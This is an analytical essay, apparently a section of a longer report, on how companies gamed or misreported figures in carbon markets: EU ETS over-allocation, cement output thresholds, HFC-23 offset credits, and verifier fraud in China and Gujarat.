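This contrast probably arose because most western European governments gave industry the allowances they expected it to need and made power stations bear the shortage. Power stations faced little competition from outside the EU, and officials believed the stations could cut emissions cheaply by burning gas instead of coal. Exaggerated reports can't easily explain the contrast, since power companies had the same reason to exaggerate as steelmakers.

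Kettner and colleagues also found that allocations matched emissions much more closely at large plants than at small ones. Among the 7,270 smallest plants, which together accounted for only 5% of emissions, the typical gap between allowances and emissions was several times an average plant's allocation. Yet their combined surplus was only 2.5%. A lot of the problem at small plants was therefore that some received too many allowances and others too few, which fits the view that officials knew little about them.

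### The price falls to almost nothing

The price stayed near €15 until late September 2006 and then fell again. Emissions from the plants in the scheme grew by only 0.3% in 2006, although the EU economy grew by 3%, according to the European Commission (2007). That left the market with a surplus for a second year. With few exceptions, companies couldn't carry first-phase allowances over into the second phase, which began in 2008, so any left over would be worthless. By December 2007 a first-phase allowance cost a few cents, while an allowance for 2008 cost more than €20.

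Treating an allowance as a bet on a shortage helps explain why the price took so long to reach zero. A company without enough allowances at the end of 2007 would have had to pay €40 for each missing tonne and also hand over an allowance from the next phase, for a total of €60 if that allowance cost €20. If traders ignored everything else, a price of €29.20 would mean they saw about a one in two chance that the market as a whole would end up short, and a price of €13.35 would mean a little over one in five. The price fell towards zero as each new piece of data made a shortage less likely.

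### Windfall profits

The companies that gained most from free allowances were not necessarily those that received more than they needed. Suppose a coal-fired power station emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity, and an allowance costs €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up allowances the station could have sold for €18, so its owner will generate only if the price of electricity covers that €18 as well as the coal. In a competitive market where such stations set the price, the price of electricity therefore rises by €18 per megawatt-hour. But if the government gave the station 90% of its allowances for free, the station pays only €1.80 per megawatt-hour for the rest and keeps the other €16.20 as a windfall.

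Grubb and Neuhoff report that generators in liberalised markets passed on most of the value of their free allowances in this way and made billions of euros in profit. France and Spain were exceptions, because government contracts or regulation set retail prices there. Other industries could in principle profit too, but they risked losing customers to producers outside Europe if they raised their prices.

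The station in the example is 10% short of allowances and may have reported its emissions accurately. It gets a windfall because allowances are given away for free. Misreporting adds to the windfall, because each extra tonne in a baseline brings roughly one extra allowance. At €20 per allowance, an extra 1% of Europe's allowances would have been worth about €420 million a year.

Together, however, companies reduced the value of the allowances they had received. Lithuania's surplus for 2005 was worth about €200 million at the market price on 24 April 2006 and €92 million four days later. Many eastern European plants probably couldn't sell in time, because several countries in the region were late in setting up the registries that companies needed for trading.

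### Over-allocation or emissions cuts?

Plants that cut their emissions have spare allowances too, so Ellerman and Buchner argue that the term over-allocation should apply only to allowances beyond what companies would have emitted without the scheme. No one can observe those emissions, so they propose an indicator, the net ratio, which compares plants that have a surplus of allowances with plants that have a shortage.

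To calculate it, one adds up the allowance surpluses of all the plants in a country, and separately the shortfalls. The difference between the two totals is the country's net position. Dividing it by the larger total gives a number between −1 and +1.

- In the United Kingdom, plants with a surplus had 14.5 million spare allowances, and plants that were short lacked 50.9 million. The ratio is (14.5 − 50.9) / 50.9, or −0.72.
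- In Lithuania, plants with a surplus had 6,906,631 spare allowances. Only three plants were short, by 7,046 altogether. The ratio is (6,906,631 − 7,046) / 6,906,631, or almost exactly +1.
- In Germany, the two sums were 46.2 million and 25.3 million, so the ratio is +0.45.

Trade and ordinary luck should leave some plants short of allowances and others with a surplus, so if almost no plant is short, the government was probably too generous. Ellerman and Buchner suspect over-allocation only in countries with a ratio above about +0.6. These countries issued 29% of all allowances and needed only about 24% to cover their emissions, so at most 5% of Europe's allowances, or about 100 million, were over-allocated. This is more than the surplus for Europe as a whole because other countries were short. The ratio can't identify the cause, because inflated baselines, an optimistic growth forecast and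 an unexpectedly weak year for industry would all push it towards +1.

The two economists also estimated how far companies had cut their emissions. They took the baselines that governments had collected, a total of 2,078 million tonnes, and adjusted them for economic growth and for the falling amount of CO2 per unit of output. On this basis, companies would have emitted about 2,150 million tonnes in 2005 without the scheme. They emitted about 143 million tonnes less, an estimated cut of almost 7%.

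But if companies inflated their baselines, this method counts the exaggeration as an emissions cut. The next table applies the same growth rate to baselines that are too high by various amounts.

| Exaggeration in the baselines | Emissions without the scheme (million tonnes) | Emissions cut (million tonnes) | Allowances beyond what companies would have needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,150 | 143 | −62 |
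| 3% | 2,086 | 79 | 2 |
| 5% | 2,043 | 36 | 45 |

The last two columns add up to the surplus of 81 million. If the baselines were accurate, governments issued fewer allowances than companies would have needed, and the whole surplus came from emissions cuts. If the baselines were about 3% too high, the cap equaled what companies would have emitted anyway. Ellerman and Buchner calculate that companies made no cuts at all only if the baselines were 5% too high in western Europe and 12% too high in the east. They consider both figures unlikely as averages, although they expect errors of that size at individual plants.

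They acknowledge that companies had an incentive to inflate their figures, but warn that "its role should not be exaggerated". Officials cross-checked the figures, and companies had reason to object if a competitor claimed too much. But companies had no reason to object when the total was too high, and where governments forecast growth sector by sector, a whole industry could benefit from the same optimistic assumption.

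Ellerman and Buchner tentatively suggest that companies cut emissions by a little over 3%, and conclude that the cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. Kettner and colleagues are more sceptical, because they think it unlikely that companies had invested in reducing emissions within the first year or that cement makers had reduced production. They think the only widespread response was to run existing equipment better, which can't save very much. Ellerman and Buchner stress that many such small changes can add up, as they had in American emissions markets. High gas prices led some power companies to burn more coal in 2005, so emissions would probably have been higher without the scheme than a simple growth trend implies, which favours the view that there were real cuts.

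A later study avoids some of these difficulties by covering all three years. Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used historical data on industrial emissions and a statistical model to estimate what each country would have emitted without the scheme. They found that governments had over-allocated about 280 million allowances, that companies had cut emissions by 247 million tonnes, and that in some places emissions were higher than they would have been, by 73 million tonnes in total. (Companies may have expected higher emissions to earn them more allowances later.)

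These estimates are uncertain. *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, a 2009 draft by Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, put over-allocation at 376 million allowances, cuts at 107 million tonnes and extra emissions at 119 million. In the draft, the scheme raised emissions by 12 million tonnes overall, whereas the published figures imply that it lowered them by 174 million. Both versions show over-allocation and emissions cuts, but their figures differ too much to establish the relative sizes of the two.

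### How much came from companies' figures

The best evidence on where the errors came from is from Germany. The Umweltbundesamt attributed 9 million of the country's 21 million surplus allowances to real emissions cuts and up to 12 million to special allocation rules. According to DEHSt's *Emissions trading* (2006), the surplus from the special rules came mainly from businesses' inflated production forecasts. DEHSt expected that it could take back at least 10 million allowances if the courts allowed the corrections. Some of the surplus was intentional, since lawmakers had been generous to plants that produce both heat and electricity.

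Companies' figures for past emissions seem to have done less damage in Germany. The voluntary survey of 2003 led officials to expect emissions of 501 million tonnes a year from plants in the scheme. DEHSt later repeated the calculation with better data and got 498 million, a difference of 0.6%. But DEHSt's *Preparations for second trading period* (2006) acknowledges that only a small share of the emissions data for 2000 to 2005 had been verified by July 2006. The estimate of 9 million tonnes of real cuts comes from comparing 2005 with average emissions of 482 million tonnes in 2000 to 2002. If companies overstated those earlier emissions by just 2%, there were no cuts.

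Germany won its case on 7 November 2007, when the Court of First Instance (2007) annulled the Commission's ban on corrections. The ruling allowed DEHSt to compare the 2004 forecasts with what the plants had produced, but by then the allowances were almost worthless.

Company records mattered less in eastern Europe, where the surpluses were largest relative to allocations. Historical data there were poor and a weak guide to fast-changing economies, so officials relied more on forecasts when they divided up allowances. Any error in Lithuania's or Poland's surplus is therefore as likely to have come from a ministry's growth assumptions as from a factory's fuel records. In Ireland, by contrast, an earlier scandal had led the government to give the technical work to an independent agency, and plants ended up 16% short of allowances. However, the government still decided the total, and Ireland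 also had a demanding Kyoto target.

Only about 10 million of Europe's 81 million surplus allowances can be traced directly to companies' own figures. Those allowances were in Germany and came from companies' forecasts. Nobody has measured how much companies exaggerated their past emissions. The checks of 2004 were too weak to rule out an average exaggeration of 1%, which would have added about 21 million allowances, a quarter of the surplus, if governments had scaled their caps to it. But if companies cut emissions by at least 50 million tonnes, as Ellerman and Buchner think, all other causes combined explain at most 31 million of the surplus allowances. Those causes include misreporting, governments' own forecasts and deliberate generosity to industry.

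## Companies that change what they do to earn a better number

From 2005, outside firms checked the annual emissions of every plant in the European carbon market, which made it harder to submit a false figure. These checks don't help when a company changes its emissions or output to reach a better figure, because it really did burn the fuel or make the cement it reported, and an honest verifier will confirm that.

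### Cutting emissions now and losing allowances later

When the European Commission released the emissions data for 2005, it suggested that governments take them into account in their allocation plans for 2008 to 2012, a practice economists call updating. Grubb and Neuhoff warned in June 2006 that companies would expect high emissions to bring them bigger allocations in future.

Under the Irish draft plan, a plant that hid a tonne in a single base year would have saved one allowance and lost 5.4 later. A plant that really cut a tonne that year would have lost just as many, so even a cut that cost nothing could have left it worse off. The plant doesn't need to be sure of the rule, either. If the price of allowances stays the same, a chance of about one in five that the government will choose this year as the base year is enough to cancel the saving. (This is the ratchet effect, with allowances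 in place of production targets.)

By June 2006, no company could change what it had emitted in 2005. The danger was that companies would expect governments to use 2006 or 2007 in the same way next time. Such an expectation may be one reason for the extra emissions that Anderson and Di Maria found in some places.

Grubb and Neuhoff rank the methods of allocating allowances by how much they distort companies' decisions. Auctions distort them least, because a company's past has no effect on what it pays. If governments hand out allowances according to a plant's capacity, owners have a reason to keep inefficient plants open. If coal plants also get more allowances than gas plants of the same size, the method favours coal. In one modelling study that Grubb and Neuhoff cite, companies build coal plants that would have been unprofitable without the carbon market. Allocation by past emissions distorts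 decisions most, since it also penalises companies for saving energy.

They do see a safer use for recent data. A government can use them to set the total for a country or an industry, then divide that total among plants by a rule that doesn't depend on them. Cutting emissions then has almost no effect on a plant's own share.

### Cement plants and the 50% threshold

From 2013, the EU calculated industrial plants' free allowances from their past output instead of their past emissions. It multiplied the output by a benchmark based on the average emission rate of the most efficient 10% of plants making the same product. The benchmark for clinker, the material ground to make cement, was 0.766 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker.

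Past output proved a poor guide, because demand for cement in several countries fell by half or more between 2007 and 2012. The EU had added thresholds so that half-idle plants wouldn't receive full allocations. A plant lost half its allowances for the next year if its output fell below 50% of the historical level, three quarters if it fell below 25%, and all of them if it fell below 10%.

A plant that used to make 1 million tonnes of clinker a year would have a full allocation for 2013 of 1,000,000 × 0.766 × 0.9427, or about 722,000 allowances, where 0.9427 is a reduction that applied to all industrial plants that year. If the plant made 480,000 tonnes in 2012, it would receive only 361,000. Making another 20,000 tonnes would double its allocation and use up only 16,000 allowances, at 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. The table uses a price of €8 per allowance, about what traders paid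 in 2012 for delivery in December 2013.

| Output without the threshold rule | Extra clinker needed (tonnes) | Value of extra allowances | Cost of extra emissions | Gain | Gain per extra tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of historical level | 20,000 | €2.89 million | €0.13 million | €2.76 million | €138 |
| 40% | 100,000 | €2.89 million | €0.64 million | €2.25 million | €22 |
| 30% | 200,000 | €2.89 million | €1.28 million | €1.61 million | €8 |

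The last column is the most the company could lose on each extra tonne of clinker and still be better off. Shipping a tonne of clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam cost roughly €20. A plant at 48% could therefore afford to export its surplus at a heavy loss, while a plant at 30% probably couldn't.

The prices and emission rates in this example come from *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015), a study of 246 clinker plants in 2012, the first year in which output counted towards the thresholds. Plants' output isn't public, so the economists inferred it from emissions, which are almost proportional to clinker production. The 2013 allocations showed which side of each threshold a plant had ended up on. To estimate what the plants would have made without the thresholds, the economists used a statistical model of how output had followed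 national cement consumption and other factors, and ran it 10,000 times to get a margin of error.

The thresholds mattered most where cement consumption had fallen below 70% of its 2007 level, as in Spain, Greece and Italy. These countries had 117 of the plants. According to the model, 50 of them should have lost allowances, but only 20 did, and an unusual number had output just above 25% or 50% of the historical level. Plants in these countries made 7.2 million tonnes (15%) more clinker than the model predicts, and those in Greece made 56% more. In the rest of Europe, where few plants were near a threshold, the study found no clear change. For the EU as a whole, it estimates 6.4 million extra tonnes of clinker (range 2.3 to 10.2 million) and 5.8 million extra tonnes of CO2, about 5% of the industry's emissions.

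Some companies moved production between their own plants. One Portuguese company raised output at one plant from 34% to 64% of its historical level, while output at its other two plants fell from 55% to 51% and from 71% to 60%. Companies in the countries with low demand also raised their net clinker exports from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mostly to Africa and Latin America. Others put more clinker into their cement in place of cheaper materials such as slag. In Spain, the share of clinker in cement rose from 76% to 82%, which made each tonne of cement more polluting.

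Without the thresholds, the plants would have received 144.5 million free allowances. The thresholds would have reduced this to 123.2 million if companies hadn't reacted. The plants actually received 138.1 million, so the rule achieved only 30% of the intended saving.

These estimates assume that the allocation rules did not affect the price or consumption of cement. Interviews with cement executives support this assumption, but standard economic theory contradicts it. The evidence that companies adjusted output on purpose is stronger, because executives said in the same interviews that they did. An AI developer that stops a training run just short of a legal compute threshold would also be changing its conduct to suit a rule, although it would benefit from doing less rather than more.

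### Refrigerant plants that earned credits for waste gas

European companies could also cover some of their emissions with offset credits from developing countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project earned one credit for each tonne of CO2, or the equivalent in other gases, that it cut from a baseline level of emissions.

By June 2010, 52% of all CDM credits had come from projects that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when chemical plants make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The CDM treated one tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of CO2. A 2005 UNFCCC paper put the cost of destroying the gas at less than $0.50 per credit.

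How much HFC-23 a plant produces depends partly on how its operators run it. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year. If it also produces 3% as much HFC-23, it can destroy 300 tonnes of the gas and earn 3.5 million credits. At 1.5%, it earns half as many. If credits sell for €10 each, the plant makes over €16 million more a year at 3% than at 1.5%. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* says that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

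The scheme's designers had foreseen the problem and set two limits. A plant could earn credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-output year from 2000 to 2004. The credited waste rate could not exceed 3%, or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years if that was lower.

Many plants then worked right up to these limits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it, and that CDM rules seemed to determine how much refrigerant they made. According to plant-level data in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for new rules by the campaign group CDM Watch, waste rates had varied a lot before the scheme, but at eleven plants they then stayed at or just above the credited rate. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached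 its output limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

The strongest evidence comes from two plants that kept running after reaching their output limits and had much lower waste rates in those months. The Changshu Haike plant in China could earn credits for a waste rate of up to 1.64%, but it averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, when producing more HFC-23 would have earned it no credits.

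The Methodologies Panel was more cautious. It confirmed that twelve plants stopped production at the limit, but pointed out that waste rates also vary with a plant's workload and the age of its catalyst. Plants also have a reason to keep the rate low, because making HFC-23 wastes fluorine they have paid for. Workload can't explain the low rate at Changshu Haike, where production was normal for the plant in those months.

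The plants did destroy the gas they received credits for. The harm came when companies in Europe used those credits to justify their own emissions. If a plant made an extra 100 tonnes of HFC-23 just to destroy it, the buyers of the credits could emit another 1.17 million tonnes of CO2, with no reduction elsewhere to offset it.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, argue that the scheme as a whole did little damage. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and found that the plants also destroyed a lot of gas without earning credits, because the limits stayed at early-2000s levels while demand for refrigerant grew. They estimate that this uncredited destruction nearly offset the undeserved credits. The result depends on how much the plants would have grown without the scheme, which nobody can observe. In one of their scenarios emissions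 rise by a quarter between 2002 and 2013, and in another they almost triple. Their conclusion is compatible with Schneider's, since he showed that plants responded to the credits and they estimated the net effect on the climate.

### Russian plants without limits

Some plants in Joint Implementation, a similar Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries, operated without such limits. *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015) reports that the operators of three Russian chemical plants removed the safeguards from their projects in 2011 and raised production of waste gases to unprecedented levels. A fourth plant had never had any safeguards. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's waste rate for sulphur hexafluoride, an even more powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2% to 16.9%.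 The four plants earned 54 million credits. The CDM's limits had still allowed plants to produce more waste gas than they needed to, but had evidently prevented increases on this scale.

Russia's government approved the projects without international oversight. For each credit, it had to cancel one of its Kyoto Protocol emission allowances, which should have given it a reason to refuse undeserved credits. But Russia had far more allowances than it needed after its industry collapsed in the 1990s, so it lost almost nothing by cancelling them. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, conclude that oversight by the host country alone isn't enough.

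### New rules and their results

Benchmarks largely solved the problem that Grubb and Neuhoff had described, because a plant no longer lost allowances when it cut its emissions per tonne of product. But companies' incentives still depended on which product the benchmark covered. A benchmark for clinker gives a cement company less reason to replace clinker with slag, while a benchmark for cement lets it buy clinker elsewhere and still collect the allowances. California's carbon market uses a benchmark that combines clinker and mineral additives to avoid both problems.

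To replace the thresholds, Branger and colleagues recommended allocating allowances in proportion to recent output, which would have reduced the cement plants' free allowances to 98.2 million. I4CE, a French climate research institute, proposed steps of about 5%. Since 2021 the EU has used a rule between the two, called dynamic allocation. If a plant's average output over two years differs from its historical level by more than 15%, its allowances change in proportion, with further adjustments in steps of about 5%. A plant producing 48% of its historical output can therefore no longer double its allocation by raising output to 50%.

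Under dynamic allocation, a plant still loses a large block of allowances if its two-year average output falls just below 85% of the historical level. A plant of the size in the earlier example would lose about 108,000 allowances, worth €0.9 million at the 2012 price but €7.6 million at €70, which is closer to prices in the 2020s. Averaging over two years makes it more expensive to stay above the threshold, but a higher carbon price increases the reward for doing so. Branger and colleagues also see a drawback in any allocation that follows output. By their figures, an extra tonne of clinker would use up 0.8 allowances and earn back about 0.72, so the price of cement would hardly reflect its emissions.

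The CDM's Executive Board suspended the HFC-23 crediting rules in 2010, and its experts proposed a new limit on the waste rate of either 1% or 1.4%, according to CDM Watch (2011). The board chose 1%. Since even Changshu Haike's rate hadn't fallen that low, plants could no longer earn more credits by raising their waste rates. But each tonne of refrigerant within the output limit still earned 117 credits, so plants still had a reason to make refrigerant that nobody needed. The new limit also didn't apply to projects in the middle of a crediting period, which lasted seven years or more, according to a campaigners' press release carried by PR Newswire.

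In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, Calel (2011) argues that a stricter limit doesn't address the underlying problem. Suppose the board announces that it won't give credits to a certain kind of plant, and a company builds one anyway. The board must then either grant credits or let the plant release its gas. Granting them is better for the climate at that point, so the company can expect the board to give in. The CDM had partly avoided this problem by giving credits only to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, but it had no such protection against old plants running longer or harder than they otherwise would have.

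Buyers could more credibly refuse the credits. New Zealand banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market in December 2012, and the EU did the same after April 2013. The bans removed most of the reward for producing extra gas, but also the payment for destroying it. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release gas equivalent to 112 million tonnes of CO2 a year if they left the scheme. Calel had suggested paying for the destruction directly through an international fund. In 2016, governments amended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to require the destruction of HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020.

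## False measurements and verifiers paid by the companies they check

The clinker and refrigerant plants mostly gamed the rules with true figures. When a company submits a false one, a carbon market relies on the verifier to find it. In most auditing systems, however, the company chooses the verifier and pays its bill. A verifier that finds too many errors may lose the client to a more lenient rival, so it has a reason to find fewer. (Firms that test AI models for the developers who hire them have the same conflict of interest.)

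### Learning to count in Beijing and Hubei

From 2013, China set up pilot carbon markets in five cities and two provinces. A team led by Da Zhang of MIT obtained confidential records from two of them, Beijing and Hubei province. MIT News' *Study evaluates China’s progress in establishing accounting measures* reports that the team compared the emissions firms reported with verifiers' later figures. For Beijing, it had complete data on 403 organisations, including universities and hospitals. Hubei's market covered 164 industrial firms, but many had never submitted their own figures, so the team could compare only 63.

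In Beijing the average gap fell from 17% of verified emissions in 2012 to 4% in 2014 and 2015. In Hubei it fell from 6% in 2014 to 5% in 2015, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Most of the errors looked innocent. A review of 1,612 verification reports from Beijing found an average of 3.7 errors per firm for 2012, of which 1.2 came from inattention and 1.6 from misunderstanding the rules. By 2015 the average had fallen to 1.9. Firms misread meters or left out equipment, and a few mixed up their units and reported up to 1,000 times too much.

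Fewer errors explain only part of the improvement. The gap shrank by 13 percentage points, and about 8 of those points remained unexplained after the researchers controlled for the number of errors in each report. The remaining errors may have been smaller, or firms may have taken more care once the government showed it was serious about climate policy.

### How the team looked for collusion

For three years the Beijing government assigned a verifier to each firm and paid for the work. In 2016, when firms reported their 2015 emissions, it made them pay and let them choose their own verifier, so a firm could now hire one that would accept a false figure.

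The researchers first estimated how strict each verifier was. A strict verifier changes figures against the firm's interest. Here that meant lowering them for 2012, the baseline year for free allowances, and raising them for later years. After allowing for differences between firms and years, they found that one of the stricter verifiers changed figures against its clients' interest by about 6 percentage points more than the market leader did.

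The researchers looked for two signs that firms had shopped for leniency and found neither. Firms with an unfavourable result one year were no more likely to change verifier the next. Those that changed in 2015 didn't choose verifiers whose reports the government's experts had rated poorly, and their gaps didn't move differently from other firms' gaps. Most of the improvement had also come before firms began to pay.

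These tests rest on a single year of free choice, in which fewer than a third of firms changed verifier. In the same year, Beijing also began having three experts rate every verification report and a second verifier, paid by the government, visit about a third of the firms. These checks found no manipulation, but they may have deterred it. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when firms pay their verifiers and nobody checks the results.

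A more basic problem is that the researchers had no independent measurement of most firms' emissions. The table shows three ways a plant that really emitted 100,000 tonnes could appear in their data.

| What happened | Firm's figure | Verifier's figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm understates and the verifier corrects it | 92,000 | 100,000 | −8% |
| The firm reports correctly | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
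| The firm understates and the verifier goes along with it | 92,000 | 92,000 | 0 |

The gap would shrink if firms learned to count accurately, but also if they learned to agree on a false figure with their verifiers. The strictness estimates compare each verifier with the market leader, so they can show that some verifiers were more lenient than others, but not that all of them were too lenient.

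The gap also wouldn't reveal a forged document. Site visits in Beijing lasted 1.2 days on average, and the verifiers spent much of that time on invoices, bills and energy records. If someone had forged a laboratory test before the visit, the firm's figure and the verifier's would contain the same error. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't rule out manipulation, and wrote that China's ability to detect it was "largely untested".

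### The coal tests of 2019 and 2020

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 with 2,162 power companies. They had to surrender allowances for their 2019 and 2020 emissions, and they received free allowances based on how much electricity they produced.

The easiest way to understate emissions was to understate the coal's carbon content. This varies a good deal from coal to coal, and each tonne of carbon becomes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2 when burned. A plant that had not tested its coal had to use a default value. According to Dialogue Earth's *Better data is key to success of China’s carbon market*, the government had set this default very high to encourage plants to test, but announced it only in December 2019. By then plants had burned most of that year's coal, and many had kept no samples.

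Suppose a plant burned 1 million tonnes of coal in 2019 that was half carbon by weight, emitting about 1.83 million tonnes of CO2. If the plant didn't test the coal and had to use a default carbon content 25% above the true one, it would have to report 2.29 million tonnes. At 50 yuan per allowance, roughly the price at the time, the missing tests would cost it about 23 million yuan.

A forged test that gave the true carbon content would have made this plant's emissions figure more accurate than the default did. But a plant that invents a test can choose the result. If it claims a carbon content of 45%, it hides 183,000 tonnes of real emissions and saves another 9 million yuan. So the amount by which a forgery lowered a plant's reported emissions doesn't show how much of its real emissions the plant hid.

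The default led more plants to submit measurements. About 66% of generating units used them for 2019 and 93% for 2020, according to a November report by S&P Global (2022). Nobody has published how many of these measurements were genuine. Emissions for the period were still overstated overall, and the ministry proposed cutting the 2021 benchmarks for free allowances by between 6.5% and 18.4%, depending on the type of unit.

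### Four companies named by the ministry

In July 2021 the authorities caught a power plant in Inner Mongolia that had falsified the dates of its coal tests. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment then sent 31 teams to check emissions reports between October and December. On 14 March 2022 it named four companies, which did two different kinds of work.

The consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou and the laboratory Liaoning Dongmei helped plants produce false evidence. Zhongtan Nengtou forged coal tests and advised plants that had kept no samples to submit fake ones, according to S&P Global (2022). Its contracts promised clients that it could turn losses on allowances into profits. Liaoning Dongmei received coal samples in batches and issued backdated reports, so that each plant appeared to have tested its coal every month.

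The other two, SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo, were verifiers that checked very little, according to Hou (2022), *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports*. The people who signed SinoCarbon's reports hadn't taken part in the work, and the company ignored forged tests and obvious calculation errors. Qingdao Xinuo's staff "walked around" plants and took photographs, and the company claimed to have checked original coal-test records that didn't exist.

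SinoCarbon blamed COVID-19 quarantine rules and said that plants had deceived it with forged documents. China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys* notes that the firm had helped the ministry design the carbon market.

A company that sells forged tests to plants has an obvious motive, but the verifiers' conduct is harder to explain because plants weren't paying the verifiers. Under the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *Administrative measures for carbon emissions trading (Trial Implementation)* (2021), provincial governments organised verification and could hire outside firms to do it. According to the ministry's *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读*, it also barred verifiers from trading allowances and from advising the plants they checked or sharing managers with them.

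The national market had, at least on paper, removed the usual conflict of interest, but two of its verifiers still let forged tests through. Dialogue Earth attributes this to provinces spending little on verification and preferring local firms to better qualified ones from elsewhere. Verifiers needed no licence. A verifier paid too little to do the job properly can skip checks without being bribed, and these two seem to have expected that nobody would repeat their work.

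The verifiers also risked little. China Policy reports that the law set no penalty for fraud by outside agencies, so regulators could only shame them publicly. The ministry did tell provinces to be cautious about hiring the named verifiers again.

### A fine of 30,000 yuan

The plants faced only a small penalty. Under the ministry's rules, a company that submitted a false emissions report had to correct it and pay a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* mentions a company in Anhui province that had to pay 20,000 yuan.

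China Policy reports that one Inner Mongolian plant underreported its emissions by about 2 million tonnes, worth 100 million yuan. Dialogue Earth, apparently describing the same case, gives a figure of at least 1 million tonnes, worth $7 million. The plant had to pay for the allowances it should have bought but faced no further penalty.

If a plant stood to gain 100 million yuan and risked a fine of 30,000, misreporting was profitable on average unless the chance of detection was above 99.97%. The rules also let the province deduct the hidden tonnes from a plant's free allowances for the next year if the plant failed to correct its report in time. That would have roughly doubled the cost of being caught and lowered the threshold to about 50%, but a plant could avoid the deduction by correcting its report after being caught. In August 2023 China made falsifying carbon data a crime, according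 to Caixin's *Falsifying Carbon Emissions Data Is Now a Crime in China* (2023).

Zhang Xiliang, the chief designer of the national market and a co-author of the pilot study, said in 2022 that many data problems came from inexperience. He also argued that some companies were using loopholes in the coal rules, which was legal and so not fraud. He may be right about many of the cases, but one forged set of coal tests was worth 100 million yuan to a plant.

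### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the two Chinese cases, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what would have happened to the plants it studied under a different system, although it concerned ordinary air and water pollution, not CO2.

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its pollution. To prevent collusion, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out properly, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Evidently many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

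Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the state's pollution regulator changed this system for some plants. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule and chose about half of them at random. For 2009 and 2010, these plants had audits under new rules:

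- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

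The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with measured pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), but the colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found 19%. An auditor who invents a reading would pick this range because it shows compliance without being suspiciously low.

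| | Plant chooses and pays auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported nearly three times as many plants just under the particulate limit as there actually were. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the change didn't come from recruiting more honest people.

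About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants that had kept the old system influenced the average considerably. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

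Accurate audits hardly raised the share of readings within the legal limits. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% above the limit, it did so in under 10%.

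### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment measured only the combined effect of the reforms. Every plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor whose work was back-checked, and there were too few plants to test each reform separately.

Bonuses are a partial exception, because they started a year later than the other reforms. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group fell through the first year, as expected if plants were cleaning up. At the start of the second year it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump in the other group. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that pay for accuracy had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could also explain the jump.

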